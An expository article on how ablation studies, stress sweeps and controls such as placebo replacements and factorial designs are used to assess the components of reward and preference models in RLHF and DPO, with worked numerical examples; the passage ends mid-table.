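# Ablation studies and stress sweeps as evidence about the components of learned preference models

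## Preference models, their components and two meanings of "margin"

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two outputs people would choose. Developers train it on thousands of comparisons in which someone has read two answers to the same question and marked the better one. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a language model called the policy writes answers, the preference model rates them, and training shifts the policy towards answers with high ratings. Because the ratings stand in for human judgement, a flaw in the preference model can become a flaw in the policy.

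A preference model has many parts, and its builders often cannot tell beforehand which of them matter. Much of the evidence comes from ablations and stress sweeps. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part and measure what changes. In a stress sweep, they worsen one condition in steps, for instance by raising the share of wrong labels in the training data, and measure the result at each step. Both procedures typically produce a table of variants whose results differ by a few percentage points.

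### From a labelled pair to a loss

Suppose a prompt asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. Answer A recommends chilling the wax and scraping it off, and answer B recommends a hot wash. If an annotator prefers A, the training record contains the prompt, with A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one.

The most common kind of preference model is the reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer, the scoring head, which turns the model's internal representation at the end of the answer into one number. To get from scores to choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

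$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. On this assumption, every answer has an underlying strength, and a person's choice depends on the two strengths, plus some noise. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

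Say the model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, so the model predicts that 77% of judgements would favour A. The logistic loss turns this prediction into a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

For the pair above, the loss is $-\log 0.77$, or about 0.26. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, which amounts to making the observed choices as probable as possible.

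If the annotator marks B as the better answer by mistake, the probability of the recorded choice drops to 0.23 and the loss rises to 1.46. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the score difference rises from 0.23 to 0.77. At this point in training, the mistaken label therefore pushes the scores more than three times as hard as the correct one would, and in the wrong direction. This is one reason researchers pay so much attention to label noise.

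The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and two reward models cannot be compared by which gives higher scores.

### The implicit reward in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. A preference model is still present, because the policy's own probabilities supply a score:

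$$\hat r = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (usually the policy before preference training), and $\beta$ is a constant the developer chooses. An answer scores high if the policy is more likely to write it than the reference model is. The full derivation includes another term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt.

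With $\beta = 0.1$, if the chosen answer has a log-probability of −42 under the policy and −50 under the reference model, its implicit reward is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. If the rejected answer's log-probabilities are −61 and −57, its implicit reward is −0.4. The difference is again 1.2 and the predicted probability again 0.77, and DPO applies the same logistic loss to this difference. Anything that depends on score differences can therefore be measured for DPO as well as for an explicit reward model.

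### The parts a study can change

A component is any part of the preference-learning system that researchers can remove or replace while they keep the rest.

| Component | What it covers | Examples of a choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison data | Prompts, answers and the judgements on them | How many pairs; which prompts |
| Label processing | The steps from a raw judgement to a training label | Reducing a five-point rating to "chosen" and "rejected" |
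| Assumed rule of human choice | The formula that links scores to choices | Bradley–Terry for pairs; Plackett–Luce for rankings |
| Loss terms | Whatever the training objective contains beyond the basic loss | A term for strength of preference |
| Ensemble | Several models whose scores the system combines | The mean of five scores, or the lowest |
| Base model | The pretrained language model under the scoring head | Its size and family |
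| Regularisation | Measures against overfitting, that is, learning the training pairs too closely | One pass through the data; a penalty on large weights |

Some of these choices discard information. Annotators often say how much better one answer is, but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to keep only which answer they preferred. Meta tried to use the strength of the preference as well when it developed its Llama 2 language models. It subtracted a number $m$ from the score difference inside the loss, with a larger $m$ for a stronger preference. If an annotator rated the chosen answer 5 and the rejected one 2, $m$ could be 3. For the wax example, the loss would then be $-\log\sigma(1.2-3)$, about 1.95 instead of 0.26, and training would keep widening a gap that the plain loss penalizes only slightly. Meta dropped the term in Llama 3 after seeing its benefit shrink with scale.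 The term's benefit thus seems to depend on the system around it, and parts of a preference model can depend on one another in the same way.

Most systems share the same assumed rule of choice, so it is easy to overlook. The Starling developers used the Plackett–Luce model, which covers complete rankings. It treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining answer. With only two answers, it reduces to Bradley–Terry.

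The order in which pairs reach the model can also count as a component. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are very similar, and the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled them into the dataset. So the developers put all the pairs from a prompt into one batch and averaged their losses.

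### Ablation and stress sweep

An ablation compares the full system with the same system after one component is removed or replaced. The difference in performance is an estimate of how much that component contributes under the test conditions. If a system picks the preferred answer in 72% of test pairs with an ensemble and 70% with a single model, the ensemble contributes an estimated two percentage points.

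A stress sweep is a series of runs in which researchers raise one adverse condition in steps, such as 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% wrong labels. It shows how fast performance falls, and whether it falls steadily or collapses past some level. Researchers can combine a sweep with an ablation by running the ensemble and the single model at every noise level to see whether the two-point difference between them grows, shrinks or changes sign. Each combination of variant and condition is a cell of the experiment.

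The word "ablation" comes from biology, where it means selectively removing or destroying tissue to learn what it does, a practice more than two hundred years old (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018, *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*). Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the term to AI in a tutorial on speech-understanding systems published in 1975. He reasoned, according to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025), that people may not know what each part contributes even to a system they designed, and that removing a part is a practical way to find out. Newell required that the system degrade gracefully, meaning that it still works, if less well, with a part missing. Neural networks often meet this condition. The finding that their performance tends to decline gradually under damage dates from the 1980s, according to *A Philosophical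 Introduction to Language Models* (2024). But the condition rules out some ablations. A reward model can be tested without its ensemble, because it is then an ordinary reward model, but without its scoring head it produces no scores to measure.

The term is now used more loosely than Newell used it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) extends it to subsets of the training data, and Hütten and colleagues note that deep-learning researchers also apply it to the tuning of settings. They add that many ablations justify a design after the fact, by showing that a new module brings a gain, and teach little about how the system works. Abramovich and Chechik (2025), in *AblationBench*, collected 230 ablations from 83 machine-learning papers and found that 59% modified a component while 41% removed one. They also found that nearly half of the submissions to ICLR, a leading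 machine-learning conference, between 2023 and 2025 drew at least one review that mentioned ablations. Researchers may therefore include an ablation table as much because reviewers expect one as because they want to learn how the system works.

Removing a part before training a model from scratch and disabling it in a finished model can lead to different conclusions about its importance. DETR is a network that finds objects in images; its encoder processes the image and its decoder locates the objects. When its designers removed the whole encoder before training, average precision fell by 3.9 points, and relying on the first decoder block instead of the last lowered it by 8.2. From such figures, Hütten and colleagues expected the decoder's attention layers to be the most sensitive part of a trained DETR. They then set randomly chosen weights to zero in the finished network, with 100 random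 draws at each level of damage. At 50% damage to the encoder's attention weights, the accuracy of the predicted boxes fell by 39 points, compared with 26 for the same damage to the decoder layers that receive the encoder's output. The two sets of figures use different measures, so their sizes are not comparable, but the order of importance had reversed. A likely reason is that a network trained without a part can learn to compensate for its absence, while the finished network was not retrained after the damage.

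In preference models, the type of component often determines whether an ablation requires retraining. A loss term acts only during training, so ablating it requires a new training run, as does ablating comparison data or label processing. But a member of an ensemble can be left out when the system combines the scores, without retraining.

### Reward margin and performance margin

To judge a preference model, researchers test it on held-out pairs, which are labelled comparisons that they kept out of training. A model can memorise the pairs it trained on, so success there proves little. Pairs that share a prompt should also stay together on one side of the split, or the test will contain near-copies of the training material. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy: the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. (High accuracy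 does not guarantee a good policy.)

Papers use the word "margin" for two quantities. The reward margin is the difference between the scores a model gives to the preferred and rejected answers in a single pair, though papers often report its average. The performance margin is the difference in a measured result, such as accuracy, between two variants of the system. The $m$ in the Llama 2 loss sets a target for the reward margin.

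Take a model X and five held-out pairs, and let model Y be a copy of X with every score multiplied by two.

| Pair | Reward margin, X | Reward margin, Y | Correct order? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Yes, both |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes, both |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Yes, both |
| 4 | −0.6 | −1.2 | No, neither |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes, both |
| Average | 0.7 | 1.4 | 80% accuracy for both |

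The average reward margin has doubled, but the performance margin in accuracy is zero because multiplying both scores by the same positive number cannot change which is higher. The predictions do become more confident. On pair 1 the predicted probability rises from 0.77 to 0.92, and on pair 4, where both models are wrong, the probability of the true preference falls from 0.35 to 0.23. The average loss falls slightly, from 0.48 to 0.45.

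A growing reward margin is still a useful sign within a single training run, and Lambert advises beginners to watch for it. Comparing margins between runs can be misleading. In DPO, the constant $\beta$ multiplies every implicit reward, so the same log-probabilities give twice the reward margin at $\beta = 0.2$ as at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Training seeds and standard deviation

A performance margin compares measurements, which vary even when the system is unchanged. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the training pairs and the initial weights of the scoring head. A number called the training seed fixes these choices. Repeating a run with the same seed should give the same model, or nearly the same, because some hardware adds small variations. A different seed gives a somewhat different model, with somewhat different accuracy.

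Suppose a team trains the full system with five seeds and measures accuracies of 71.2%, 72.6%, 70.9%, 72.0% and 71.3%. The mean is 71.6%. The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically lie from the mean:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the accuracy of run $i$, $\bar a$ is the mean and $n$ is the number of runs. The five deviations are −0.4, 1.0, −0.7, 0.4 and −0.3; their squares add up to 1.90; division by four gives 0.475, and the square root is about 0.7 points. (The divisor is $n-1$ because the mean comes from the same five runs, which makes the deviations slightly too small.)

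If the team removes a component, trains once and measures 72.1%, the reduced system has a performance margin of 0.5 points over the full system's mean. This does not establish that the component does harm, because the margin is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds and the full system reached 72.6% in one of its five runs.

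## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

Removing a component often changes something else. If a team removes a fifth of the comparisons, for example, the training run becomes shorter. How much a component seems to contribute therefore depends partly on what the team puts in its place.

### From a claim to a comparison

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises researchers to write down a falsifiable hypothesis before running an experiment. "Averaging five reward models raises pairwise accuracy on prompts absent from training" is specific enough to test, while "the ensemble is better" is too vague.

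Consider a loss that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, introduced. Annotators mark the chosen answer as slightly better ($m=1$), better ($m=2$) or much better ($m=3$), and the loss for each pair is multiplied by that number:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m\,\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose a team claims that these weights raise accuracy because the strength of a preference provides information that the choice alone does not. An ablation would test this claim as follows.

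1. State the claim, with the outcome and the conditions. Here the outcome is pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs.
2. Choose the removal or replacement that would refute it. Setting every $m$ to 1 tests whether the weights help. It does not test the reason, because the weights also make the training signal larger. For the wax pair, with its score difference of 1.2, a weight of 3 raises the loss from 0.26 to 0.79 and triples its slope. Shuffling the values of $m$ among the pairs keeps the same weights in the same proportions but breaks their link with the annotators' judgements. If the model does as well with shuffled weights, the stated reason is wrong.
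3. Hold the rest fixed: the pairs, the base model, the number of updates, the test set and the rule for choosing the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training).
4. Retrain every version from the same starting point, with several seeds.
5. Compare the versions on the outcome named in step 1, and report the result even if the reduced system wins.

Suppose accuracy falls from 72% to 70% when every weight is set to 1, and the fall is clearly larger than the variation between seeds. The team can conclude that the weights help in this system, given its other components, its data and its test. It needs the shuffled version to conclude that they help for the reason given. The result also doesn't show that the weights would help elsewhere. Meta's margin term, which also used preference strength, brought less improvement once Meta had scaled up its data. If accuracy doesn't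 fall, that result is specific to the system too, because another component may be providing the same benefit.

### The ablations of 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran a set of ablations on a neural reward model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their agents learned to control simulated robots and play Atari games without seeing the true reward. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds and picked the better one. The reward model learned from these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the sum of the predicted rewards over each clip. The agent learned to maximise the predicted reward, and the person kept comparing new clips while it trained.

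For the ablations, a program replaced the person and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Results for the robot tasks are averages over five runs with 700 of these labels each, and results for the Atari games are averages over three runs with 5,500 each.

| Ablation | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| Random queries | The system picked clip pairs at random; normally it picked those on which the ensemble members disagreed most |
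| No ensemble | One reward model replaced the ensemble, and the system picked pairs at random |
| No online queries | All comparisons came from the beginning of training |
| No regularisation | The penalty on large weights was gone; dropout, which switches off random units during training, stayed |
| No segments | Single frames replaced clips (robot tasks only) |
| Target | The reward model learned to predict the true total reward of a clip, with a squared-error loss, in place of comparisons |

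In the run without online queries, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. This run used as many labels as the full system, so a shortage of labels cannot be the cause. Christiano and colleagues say this happens because the agent, as it improves, reaches situations that the early clips never showed. The rallies support this explanation better than a lower score alone would, because they show which part of the reward the model missed.

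Replacing comparisons with true scores made performance much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied a lot and made them hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards so that essentially only the sign remained, neither kind of label was consistently better.

The "no ensemble" run changes two things at once. Without an ensemble there is no disagreement to measure, so the method of choosing pairs has to go as well. A direct comparison with the full system therefore mixes the two effects. The "random queries" run offers a way out: it keeps the ensemble but also picks pairs at random, so the difference between these two reduced systems isolates the ensemble. This matters here because choosing pairs by disagreement turned out to *harm* performance on some tasks, and that harm could hide a benefit from averaging. (Which of two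 parts a team removes first can also change the apparent credit of each, a problem for the next section.)

The result of the clip experiment depends on what is held equal. With the number of labels fixed, single frames did far worse than clips. But longer clips were more useful per clip and less useful per frame, so an experiment that fixed the number of frames would have favoured short ones. The researchers chose the length based on how much human time the comparisons took. People needed a while to understand any clip, however short, so the researchers used the shortest length at which viewing time began to grow in proportion to clip length.

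The list omits the full system's assumption that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption, which is meant to account for human error, changes the predicted probability from $\sigma(\Delta)$ to $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta)+0.05$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the clips' summed rewards. The program that supplied the labels made no errors, so removing the assumption in these experiments would have provided little evidence about its value with real people.

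### Side effects of a removal

The loss of the query method was easy to spot, but other side effects are less visible because they appear only in the training budget or the size of the updates.

| Component removed | What else changes | A fairer comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the comparison data | Fewer labels and, with one pass through the data, fewer updates | Remove the same number of randomly chosen pairs |
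| An ensemble of five | Parameters and computation fall to a fifth | Train one larger model with the same total computation |
| Weights in the loss | The average size of the gradient, which sets how far each update moves the model | Shuffle the weights, or use their average for every pair |
| An added layer | Fewer parameters | Keep a layer of the same size but withhold the input that supposedly makes it useful |

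In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) explicitly matched one of these quantities. They trained world models, which predict the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. The training signal was a program's judgment of which of two predicted next states was closer to the truth. In the Bradley–Terry formula, they replaced the reward score with the log-probability that the model assigns to each prediction.

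One component of the RENEW method selects the starting states for comparisons, favouring those on which the members of a three-model ensemble disagree. The baseline draws starting states uniformly. From each starting state, the method generates $K$ candidate predictions, finds the best and pairs it with each of the others, which yields $K-1$ labels. Each update covers 64 states and so uses $64(K-1)$ labels, or 64 at $K=2$ and 448 at $K=8$.

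The researchers wanted to vary $K$ with a fixed budget of 10,000 labels. If the baseline had kept using 64 labels per update while RENEW used 448, the baseline would have received seven times as many updates. They therefore gave the baseline $64(K-1)$ labels per update as well, so that both methods made 156 updates at $K=2$ and 22 at $K=8$. These are the prediction errors on a 3×3 sliding-tile puzzle, averaged over five seeds, with 95% confidence intervals:

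| | $K=2$ | $K=4$ | $K=8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform choice of states | 1.26 ± 0.03 | 1.58 ± 0.08 | 1.94 ± 0.10 |
| RENEW | 1.29 ± 0.09 | 1.65 ± 0.08 | 2.03 ± 0.05 |

Within each column, only the choice of starting states varies, and it has little effect. Without the matching, the baseline would probably have looked much better than RENEW at $K=8$, only because it had trained for longer.

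Comparisons *across* the columns are another matter. Error rises with $K$ for both methods, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute to the falling number of updates. It is a plausible explanation, but eight candidates from one state might also yield labels that largely repeat one another. The quantities obey a simple identity:

$$\text{labels} = \text{updates} \times \text{states per update} \times (K-1)$$

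If $K$ changes, the number of labels, the number of updates or the number of states per update must also change. Keeping 156 updates of 64 states at $K=8$ would take about 70,000 labels. Keeping both the 10,000 labels and the 156 updates would leave only about nine states per update. Which quantities to hold fixed therefore has to depend on the claim being tested. If labels are expensive, it makes sense to fix their number and let the number of updates vary, as long as the result isn't attributed to $K$ alone.

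The same component did help in other experiments. When the researchers started from pretrained world models and used 100,000 labels with $K=2$, RENEW reached an error of 0.21 on the sliding-tile puzzle, against 0.42 for uniform sampling. On Mountain Car, a simple control task, uniform sampling did better at $K=2$, with an error of 0.0004 against RENEW's 0.0050. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that a model trained from scratch is uncertain nearly everywhere, so there is little to target, while a pretrained one has distinct weak spots. Any one of these experiments alone could easily have led to too general a conclusion about targeted queries.

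### Bradley–Terry and regression on the same answers

Replacing the loss while keeping everything else the same is harder than changing only the batch size, because different losses often need different labels. A regression reward model learns to predict the rating that people gave a single answer, typically with a squared-error loss. A Bradley–Terry model learns from choices between two answers. If one model trains on a public set of ratings and the other on a public set of choices, a difference between them may come from the prompts, the answers or the annotators rather than the loss.

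Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label on the same prompts and answers, so that each method had labels in its own format. Annotators rated each answer on five-point scales, then said which of the two they preferred and by how much. The researchers collected these preferences directly because the simpler approach, deriving them from the ratings, had produced disappointing Bradley–Terry models in early trials. That conversion also loses information, since annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had equal helpfulness ratings.

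All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The results below are scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons that averages accuracy over four categories.

| Reward model | RewardBench |
| --- | --- |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, strength subtracted inside the loss (as in Llama 2) | 91.5 |
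| Bradley–Terry, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |

If the researchers had tested only the plain Bradley–Terry loss, they would have reported a 1.5-point advantage for regression, but its advantage over the best Bradley–Terry variant is only 0.3 points. They conclude that the type of model matters little as long as the loss makes full use of the labels. The figures only partly support this, since the Llama 2 variant also uses the strength of each preference and gains nothing from it. They attribute this to the variant penalising predictions that are already correct. For a pair with a score difference of 1 and a strength of 3, subtracting the strength from the difference gives a loss of 2.13, while multiplying the loss by the strength gives 0.94. Shuffling the strengths, as in the procedure above, would help show how much of the gain from multiplication comes from the annotators' information.

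The comparison is better matched than its predecessors, but several things still differ. Regression made two passes through its data and Bradley–Terry one, because further passes led to overfitting. Training took 24 node-hours for regression and 8 for Bradley–Terry. The researchers also discarded preference pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, which left 6,766 training pairs from a dataset of about 10,000 prompts. For every model, they then evaluated up to four checkpoints on RewardBench and reported the highest score. Choosing a checkpoint on the test itself pushes scores upwards, and a difference of 0.3 points could easily depend on it. (They also searched for a learning rate for each variant, a form of retuning that has its own section below.)

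A further experiment started Bradley–Terry training from the finished regression model, which had scored 93.0. Training with the strength-multiplied loss raised the score to 93.7. The resulting model had seen both sets of labels and had trained for longer, so the gain might have come from the extra training alone. As a control, the plain loss was used from the same starting point with the same pairs, and that model scored only 92.7, so more data and more training were evidently not enough to produce the gain.

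### Placebo replacements

In a drug trial, a placebo resembles the treatment but lacks the active ingredient. Similarly, a placebo replacement in an ablation keeps a component's size or form but lacks the property that supposedly makes it work. The shuffled strengths are an example.

For training data, the usual placebo is to remove a random subset of the same size. Suppose a dataset has 40,000 pairs, 8,000 of them about mathematics. The full model reaches 72.0% accuracy, and without the mathematics pairs it reaches 69.5%. Losing any 8,000 pairs might cause part of this 2.5-point drop, so the team removes 8,000 random pairs and gets 71.2%. Having less data then accounts for about 0.8 points, and losing the mathematics content for the remaining 1.7. These are estimates, since a random fifth of the data will include about 1,600 mathematics pairs. The team should also repeat the random removal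 several times, because a single draw may take unusually useful or useless pairs.

Such a control would be informative for the work of Wang and colleagues, who trained models to write out a justification before naming the better answer. Using up to three human justifications per pair gave a RewardBench score of 88.1, and using one gave 86.1. They attribute the difference to the variety of the reasoning. However, the one-justification version had only 6,287 training texts, compared with 23,487 in the full version, so quantity may matter too. In early trials, a second pass through the data changed little, which suggests the number of updates doesn't explain the difference. Removing the justifications altogether, so that the model learned only to name the better answer, raised the score to 90.0.

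Random vectors serve as placebos for components inside a network. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of language models: a base model and a "thinking" model trained from it to reason at length before answering. They steered the base model by adding vectors to its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Each vector was meant to induce one type of reasoning step, and signals from the thinking model determined which vector to apply and when. For two pairs, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, steering closed about 77% of the accuracy gap on two sets of mathematics problems.

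They then replaced the learned vectors with random ones of the same norm, but kept the choice of category and the network that sets the steering strength. The share of the gap recovered fell to −28% for one pair and −13% for the other, meaning the steered models did worse than the unsteered base models. Steering by the same amount in a random direction therefore does not produce the benefit. When they instead kept the learned vectors but picked one at random each time, steering still closed 20% to 28% of the gap, which suggests that the vectors share some general usefulness.

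Random vectors do harm, though, so they are a poor baseline for the *size* of the benefit. The gap between −28% and 77% is 105 points, but part of it is damage done by the random vectors. Compared with no steering, the gain is 77%. It is best to report both comparisons, using the unsteered model to measure the gain and the random vectors to rule out a rival explanation.

### Switching a part off in a trained model

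Venhoff and colleagues did not retrain the language models in their test. Retraining without a part measures how well developers can do without it, whereas switching it off in a finished model measures how much that model depends on it. The results can differ, as they did with DETR. Switching parts off also takes much less computation, so researchers can test hundreds of internal parts one by one. For example, they could disable an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) in a reward model and see whether the model's preference for long answers weakens.

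The rest of the network still needs some value from the disabled part. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the main options. Here, $A(x)$ is the part's normal value on input $x$.

- Zero ablation replaces $A(x)$ with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the average of $A$ over many inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with $A(x')$, the value on another, randomly drawn input.
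- Optimal ablation replaces it with the single constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M(x,a)$ is its output with the part fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them.

A toy scorer that squares one internal value shows how much the choice can matter. If that value is 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs, the intact scores are 1, 4 and 9.

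| Replacement value | Scores after ablation | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero: 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 32.7 |
| Resample: 1, 2 or 3 at random | 1, 4 or 9 at random | 21.8 |
| Mean: 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 11.3 |
| Optimal: about 2.16 | 4.67, 4.67, 4.67 | 10.9 |

All four replacements are independent of the input, so each removes all the information the part carried about the input. But the part appears three times as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation.

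Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can cause damage. Deletion removes information about the input, and spoofing adds false information. For example, a resampled value may lead the network to treat the input as a different one, and a zero may be a value that never occurred in training. An estimate of importance should reflect only deletion. The optimal constant deletes as much information as the other replacements, so any additional damage they cause must come from spoofing.

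They measured this in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences that end with a choice between two names, such as one in which Mary and John go to the store and Mary gives the apple to someone. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So on this task, most of the damage measured with the common methods came from the replacement. Optimal ablation requires researchers to search for the constant by gradient descent, and it still gives the rest of the network no chance to adapt.

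Even a well-chosen replacement does not show that a part is specific to the behaviour under study. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the components that mattered most for each of six tasks in five language models. On most tasks, disabling these components reduced accuracy more than disabling random components matched in number and type, so the effect was not just a loss of capacity. But disabling the components identified for other tasks reduced accuracy nearly as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points under one method of identifying components and 5.4 under another. The sets overlapped heavily, mostly in large blocks that the models used across tasks, though sets of individual neurons were much more specific. If a reward model does worse on safety questions after researchers disable a part, they should check whether it also does worse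 on unrelated subjects, such as cooking and arithmetic.

An ablation's result can reverse depending on how much of the input it covers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied networks that estimate ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, from heart ultrasounds. To test whether the networks use the ventricle in the image, they replaced it with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan. Blacking it out would have left a conspicuous dark patch, and a network might have responded to the patch itself. As a control, they did the same replacement on a region of equal area.

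Experts had traced the ventricle in two of the 32 frames of each clip, so it was natural to replace it only there. This moved one network's estimate by 0.0173 on average, compared with 0.0182 for the control region, a ratio of 0.95. When Han and Kim replaced the region in all 32 frames, the ratio rose to 2.0 in the same network. The two-frame test had missed the network's use of the ventricle because the other 30 frames supplied the missing information. Reward models may well behave similarly, because signs of an answer's length or tone are spread over many words. Disabling part of the model at a few positions could therefore leave the score unchanged even if the model depends heavily on that part.

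## Separating components that affect one another

One component of a preference model can compensate for another, as the untouched frames did in the heart-ultrasound experiment. Some components also need others to work. Choosing clip pairs by disagreement, for instance, requires an ensemble. In both cases, a component's measured contribution depends on which others are present.

### Three designs for two components

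Suppose a team adds two components to a plain reward model. Component A is an ensemble, and component B is a filter that discards training pairs with doubtful labels. The four possible systems reach these pairwise accuracies, in per cent:

| | Without B | With B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without A | 70 | 73 |
| With A | 74 | 75 |

One design is to remove each component in turn from the full system. Accuracy falls from 75 to 73 without A and to 74 without B, so A appears to add 2 points and B 1 point. These gains total 3 points, although the two components together raised accuracy by 5.

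Another design starts from the baseline and adds components one at a time. If the team adds A first, accuracy rises from 70 to 74, then to 75 when it adds B, so A gets 4 points and B gets 1. If it adds B first, B gets 3 points and A gets 2. The credits now always add up to the total gain of 5 points, but the split depends on the order, which may just be the order in which the developers thought of the components.

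A factorial design runs every combination. It contains all the comparisons above, and it also gives the interaction, the amount by which one component's effect changes when the other is present:

$$I = y_{AB} - y_A - y_B + y_0 = 75 - 74 - 73 + 70 = -2$$

Here $y_0$ is the baseline's accuracy and the other subscripts list the components present. A adds 4 points without B and 2 with it, so the interaction is −2. Starting from B gives the same value. A negative interaction means that the components partly do the same job, which is plausible here because both limit the damage from wrong labels. If the interaction were zero, all three designs would give the same credits. The second factor can also be a condition, such as the share of wrong labels in a stress sweep.

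To get a single credit per component that doesn't depend on the order, researchers can average over all orders. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from the game theory of dividing a joint profit among partners. For A it is (4 + 2)/2 = 3, and for B it is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. For $k$ components, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

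where $v(S)$ is the accuracy with the set $S$ of components present, and the sum covers every set that lacks component $i$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$. Shapley values always add up to the total gain, here 5.

Shapley values don't replace the four accuracies. If the filter is already in place and the team wants to know whether the ensemble is worth its computation, the relevant number is the 2 points the ensemble adds to the filter. Accuracies of 70, 73, 72 and 75 would also give Shapley values of 3 and 2, with no interaction.

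### Redundancy and dependence

Two extreme cases show how badly a one-at-a-time design can mislead.

| | Baseline | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant | 70 | 74 | 74 | 74 | −4 |
| Dependent | 70 | 70 | 70 | 74 | +4 |

If the components are redundant, removing either one from the full system doesn't change the score. A team that therefore drops both as useless will lose 4 points. If the components are dependent, adding either one to the baseline has no effect, while removing either one from the full system lowers the score by all 4 points. Each component's Shapley value is 2 in both cases, so Shapley values can't be used to distinguish redundancy from dependence.

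A common compromise is to test each component alone and then all of them together. *DCPO* (2025) tests three changes to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) this way. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. The combination performed best, which the paper attributes to synergy between the changes. But synergy requires a joint gain larger than the sum of the separate gains, and a combination can outperform each of its parts without meeting that condition. In the worked example, both components together reach 75, more than A's 74 or B's 73, yet the interaction is negative.

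The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it, and near the top of a scale, components can look redundant because there is little room left to improve. Suppose A and B each halve the number of errors, whatever else is in the system. From a baseline of 90% accuracy, each alone reaches 95%, and together they reach 97.5%. The combined gain is 2.5 percentage points less than the sum of the separate gains, which looks like redundancy. But as a proportion of the remaining errors, each component has the same effect with or without the other.

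### An example with all eight combinations

*On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) reports a complete design for three components. The paper is about drug design, but its training loop resembles that of a policy. A model proposes molecules, a scoring program rates a limited number of them, and the model trains on the ratings. Density entropy regularisation (DER) adds reward for molecules that the current model is unlikely to produce. CVaR shaping concentrates training on the top fifth of the scores. Thompson sampling selects which molecules to rate, sometimes choosing uncertain candidates over those with better predicted scores.

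The scores below are the best found within 1,000 ratings, averaged over 30 combinations of target protein and seed.

| | Neither CVaR nor Thompson | CVaR | Thompson | Both |
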